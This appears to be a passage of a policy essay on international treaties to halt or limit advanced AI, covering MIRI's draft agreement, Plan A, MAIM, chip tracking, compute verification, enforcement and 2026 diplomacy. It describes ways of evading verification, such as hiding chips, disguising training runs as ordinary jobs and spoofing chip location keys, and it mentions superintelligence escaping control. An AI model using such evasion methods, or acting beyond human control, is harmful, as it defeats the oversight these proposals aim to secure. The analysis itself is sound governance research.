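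| What happens to violators | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force | Their rival destroys their newer data centers | The convention would decide |
| When the limits end | When AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous | About 2040, or later if alignment is unsolved | After one month, unless the convention agrees on more |

A month's pause would use up between a tenth and a third of the current American lead, so the United States could pause that long and still stay ahead. But a month is very little time to write a treaty, even with AI's help.

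### One project for the whole world

Governments could also let the dangerous work continue in only one place. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. No country would have to fear that a rival would develop it first, since there would be no rival projects.

The best-known model for agreed international limits is the Baruch Plan. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with the uranium mines, and license and inspect the rest. The American report on which he based the plan had suggested spreading the authority's plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, everyone would know, and other countries would still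 have plants on theirs. Baruch added that violators should be punished swiftly and that no country should be able to veto the punishment.

The plan failed largely because neither side would take the first risk. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union opened its territory to inspectors and gave up its own program. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic bombs and destroying the existing ones first. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto in the UN, where the United States could usually count on a majority. In July, during the negotiations, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

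Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan, given Stalin's lack of interest. But newer proposals avoid some of Baruch's mistakes. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would stop at the same time, and each would have a veto. Kokotajlo wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks this would slow both countries, because Chinese progress largely depends on American progress.

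If alignment is as hard as MIRI believes, an international team could lose control of superintelligence just as a national one could, which is a problem the atomic authority did not have. The team would still need to know when to stop, even though it would be under less pressure to hurry.

### Counting chips and finding data centers

Inspectors can count missiles, but AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, so most proposals have inspectors track AI chips instead. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because advanced AI requires it.

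Inspectors would start counting chips at the factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data center, and use sales records to trace chips already in use. China's own chip industry would need inspectors too. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

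The next step is to look for undeclared data centers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find those with 100,000 H100s and can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find, so enforcing their own threshold of 16 would depend on honest reporting, police work and informants. The draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum.

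A country could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. Any one country could face up to 20 of these inspections a year, and inspectors would have to get access within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. This veto makes the agreement acceptable to both countries, but it also makes it harder for them to check on each other, which is where their rivalry matters most.

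Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote some of the scenario, reports an estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent could still provide a lot of computing power. For a country with the equivalent of 5 million H100s, it would be 75,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than four hours at the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume.

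The danger from the hidden chips depends on the agreement. The AI Futures Project calculates that a project using them would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, and Kokotajlo says it could not keep pace with the legal projects. Scher and colleagues worry about the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Under Plan A, a cheater has to catch up with legal projects that are still improving, whereas under a halt even a slow cheater could eventually get ahead because no one else is advancing.

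### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors inside a data center have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. With the methods of 2025, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running one, so connecting the chips with slow cables could prevent large training runs while still allowing ordinary use. Inspectors can also look for clues in power use and heat.

Operators could also declare every job that their chips run, and inspectors could rerun some of them to check whether the results matched. Suppose an operator disguised a forbidden training run as 200 ordinary jobs. If inspectors reran a random 2 percent of all jobs, and rerunning a false job always exposed it, they would have a 98 percent chance of catching at least one of the 200. But this works only if the operator cannot leave jobs off the list, so inspectors would need recording equipment that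 the operator could not tamper with.

Much of that equipment did not exist in finished form in 2026. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* offers a first general design, meant to be criticized on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a proposal, many pieces of which still need extensive work. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips with built-in monitoring that could resist a determined government. A chip that reports its location, for instance, would prove it with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Until the technology is ready, inspectors would have to stay on site or make sure the chips were switched off.

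Cost is a smaller obstacle. Kokotajlo puts the initial hardware at less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data center. Harack, Trager and colleagues say in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that rules for data centers could become verifiable within a few years with serious effort. They expect much more political resistance to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

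None of these methods shows directly whether an AI is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares this with a problem under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable test can yet show what an AI system might do, and the methods for examining its internal workings are too immature to settle a dispute between governments.

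AI progress has also made the task harder since MIRI published its draft. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of August 2025, running existing models did not obviously seem likely to bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that once AI could automate much of AI research, governments would need more intrusive inspections to monitor how people used AI as well as how they trained it. AI now writes most of Google DeepMind's code, though under human guidance, so a treaty based on the 2025 draft might already need stricter inspections than its designers planned.

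### Would militaries give up the most dangerous AI?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a moratorium to fail because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and neither side could trust the other to stop. For example, if tests showed that a model was good at hacking, a government might see that as a reason to speed up.

Governments have sometimes given up weapons that their armed forces wanted, including the missiles banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but AI is harder to limit. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), a study of arms control across modern military technologies by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, found that agreements are more difficult when inspectors cannot easily tell military uses from civilian ones, because they then need more intrusive access. Agreements are also more difficult when a technology is used throughout a country's armed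 forces and economy, because that access exposes other secrets. Inspecting a military data center, for example, could reveal far more about the rest of a country's armed forces than inspecting a missile silo.

Both problems apply to AI. A limit on total computing power partly avoids them, since inspectors can tell that a training run is too large without knowing its purpose, but they would still have to enter sensitive places. MIRI's draft allows lighter physical inspections at such sites, with more automated monitoring. This would make the agreement easier for generals to accept, but it could also give them somewhere to hide a forbidden project.

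The history of biological weapons shows that this danger is real. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them and then secretly ran an enormous program, which the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. Because the convention had no inspections, this history supports Hendrycks and colleagues' view that an unverified promise is worth little, but it does not show that inspections would fail.

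### What if algorithms keep improving?

Better algorithms would weaken limits on chips, just as they would make projects harder to sabotage. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a legal cluster of 16 H100s that once needed two years to train a model could train an equally capable one in about 27 days.

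Progress can also come suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computation as two ordinary years of progress. A comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replies that such leaps are rare, at least among methods that need far less computing power than the leading models. If so, a leap is unlikely in any single year, but the chance of one grows over a halt that has to last for decades.

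MIRI's draft would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues dislike this but consider it necessary. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. A handful of people developing a completely new kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

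Such surveillance could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that racing is worse for freedom, because superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology on earth. That comparison is convincing if superintelligence is close, but otherwise governments would be restricting research for a long time to prevent a distant threat.

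Under Plan A, researchers could continue their work but would have to publish what they find, and governments would decide which methods are too dangerous to use. The collection of forbidden methods would grow, and any country could start using them as soon as it left the agreement. Astral Codex Ten accepts that the deal could not last forever, so Plan A is designed to finish its work within a decade or two.

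### Do great powers ever bind themselves?

The political scientist Nathan Sears, whose work Seva Gunitsky discussed in September 2026, studied why great powers so often fail to act together against threats to all of humanity. He argued that they tend to treat such threats as matters of national security, so each asks how the technology will affect its rivals. Cooperation then depends on whether they can agree that the threat to humanity is more important. They failed to agree in 1946, when the United States saw the atomic bomb as an advantage and the Soviet Union saw it as a threat it had to match.

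Kokotajlo thinks leaders have a more selfish reason to limit AI than they had to limit nuclear weapons. A country's own bombs are very unlikely to turn on it, and a president cannot easily use them to become a dictator at home. Superintelligence could turn on the country that built it, and it could help a president become a dictator. This gives both governments a reason to sign, but only if they believe these dangers are real. An ambitious leader might also find AI attractive because it is useful in domestic politics.

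Even if the United States and China both feared advanced AI, they would still have to settle which of them an agreement favored. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions most likely to make Washington refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspectors could confirm that both sides were complying with an agreement, but inspections would not resolve this dispute over whether its terms were fair.

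Under one possible trade, set out in MIRI's draft, the coalition would normally approve sales of AI chips between members. China could then buy chips that Washington now withholds, in return for letting inspectors see how it used them. Sales of the machines that make chips would need American consent. China would gain computing power but still depend partly on a rival, a dependence it has spent years trying to avoid.

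A reply in the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* defends Plan A's "relatively structureless" approach, in which governments would handle most disputes case by case, arguing that it would still be better than the current situation. That may be true, but governments would be settling those disputes under great pressure. The Baruch Plan failed over questions of timing and voting even though its supporters had thought about them in detail.

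### Treaties need threats, and threats need inspectors

A treaty does not restrain a government that wants to break it unless other governments are willing to enforce it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made this point in Time in March 2023, when he called for a worldwide halt to large training runs. He wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even if the country that owned it had never signed the agreement.

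MIRI's draft agreement sets out an enforcement procedure. A member accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The coalition can then demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may sabotage or bomb the project. A country that attacks has to announce its purpose and what would make it stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate if the attack is necessary and proportionate. A country can leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it has to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and can still be attacked if it then pursues superintelligence.

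These attacks are very similar to those threatened under MAIM, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes Plan A's enforcement as a version of MAIM. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without bombing its rival's homeland. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the rival country.

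Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that neither country is likely to go through with it. Plan A slows research but lets countries keep building data centers, so the world's computing power grows about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 could therefore take about 14 hours in 2040, and a government that needed several days to detect cheating and respond would be too late.

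A government might also hesitate to attack for fear of retaliation. If China destroyed America's data centers, it would expect to lose its own, along with the chip factories and robots that most of its economy would by then depend on. Such restraint keeps the peace under mutual assured destruction, but under Plan A it would let the country that broke the deal win. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the attack without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but it would conflict with Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions. Forethought prefers an initial halt to building new computing capacity, so that a broken deal would be less dangerous.

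Deterrence depends on verification as much as agreed limits do. In the earlier example, an intelligence agency watched 12 labs, and only 16 percent of its alarms were correct. Suppose inspectors visited each suspected lab, confirmed 90 percent of the real intelligence recursions and wrongly accused 2 percent of the innocent labs. About 89 percent of their accusations would be correct. A government could threaten to act on evidence that good, but acting on the original alarms would mostly punish innocent labs.

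Under MAIM, the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, states would threaten sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI would have states agree to inspections first, so that the threat of force is legitimate. The main difference is consent, because a government that signs a treaty has agreed to a numerical limit, let inspectors in and accepted in advance what will happen if it cheats, whereas under MAIM it has to guess where its rival's red line is. A limited attack under a treaty is therefore less likely to look like the start of a war, and an innocent government has a way to prove its innocence. Countries that keep the agreement can also continue to buy and use chips.

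Consent also has limits, because a country that never signed has not agreed to anything, and one that has decided to cheat may no longer care what it promised. The United States and China would also keep their nuclear weapons, so attacking either would be about as dangerous with a treaty as without one. The treaty would mainly reduce how often anyone had to consider an attack.

### What governments were willing to discuss in late 2026

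Scher and colleagues outline six stages for reaching their proposed agreement. States would start with joint declarations and research on verification, then move to secure communication and confidential reports about dangerous systems, and only later adopt binding limits. The United States and China are still near the start of this sequence. They have agreed on a dialogue and a channel for incidents, but not on exchanging lists of data centers or giving notice of large training runs.

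China has been more willing than the United States to talk about international governance. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it called for keeping AI under human control, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Both proposals stress every country's right to develop AI and share in its benefits, and neither would cap the size of training runs. They would give China more influence over the rules and weaken the case for American chip controls, so they are not good evidence that Beijing would accept a halt.

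The American government has opposed global rules more openly. In September 2025 one of its officials told the United Nations that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", and Trump repeated his opposition when he met Xi in November 2026.

Negotiations over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, have made more progress, but very slowly. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

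China has said for years that it supports a ban on some autonomous weapons, but it has defined them so narrowly that the ban might cover very little. Its definition requires, among other things, that a weapon be impossible to stop once launched, and few commanders would want such a weapon. Governments may similarly find it easy to ban "superintelligence" if they can define it as something that none of them is building.

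The Geneva talks would not limit how powerful AI becomes, and they concern the kind of mobile military technology that Harack and colleagues consider especially hard to regulate. But they do show that the major military powers can agree to negotiate about AI that their armed forces want. Governments spent 13 years deciding whether to begin negotiating, which would be too slow if an intelligence explosion takes months, as many who forecast one expect.
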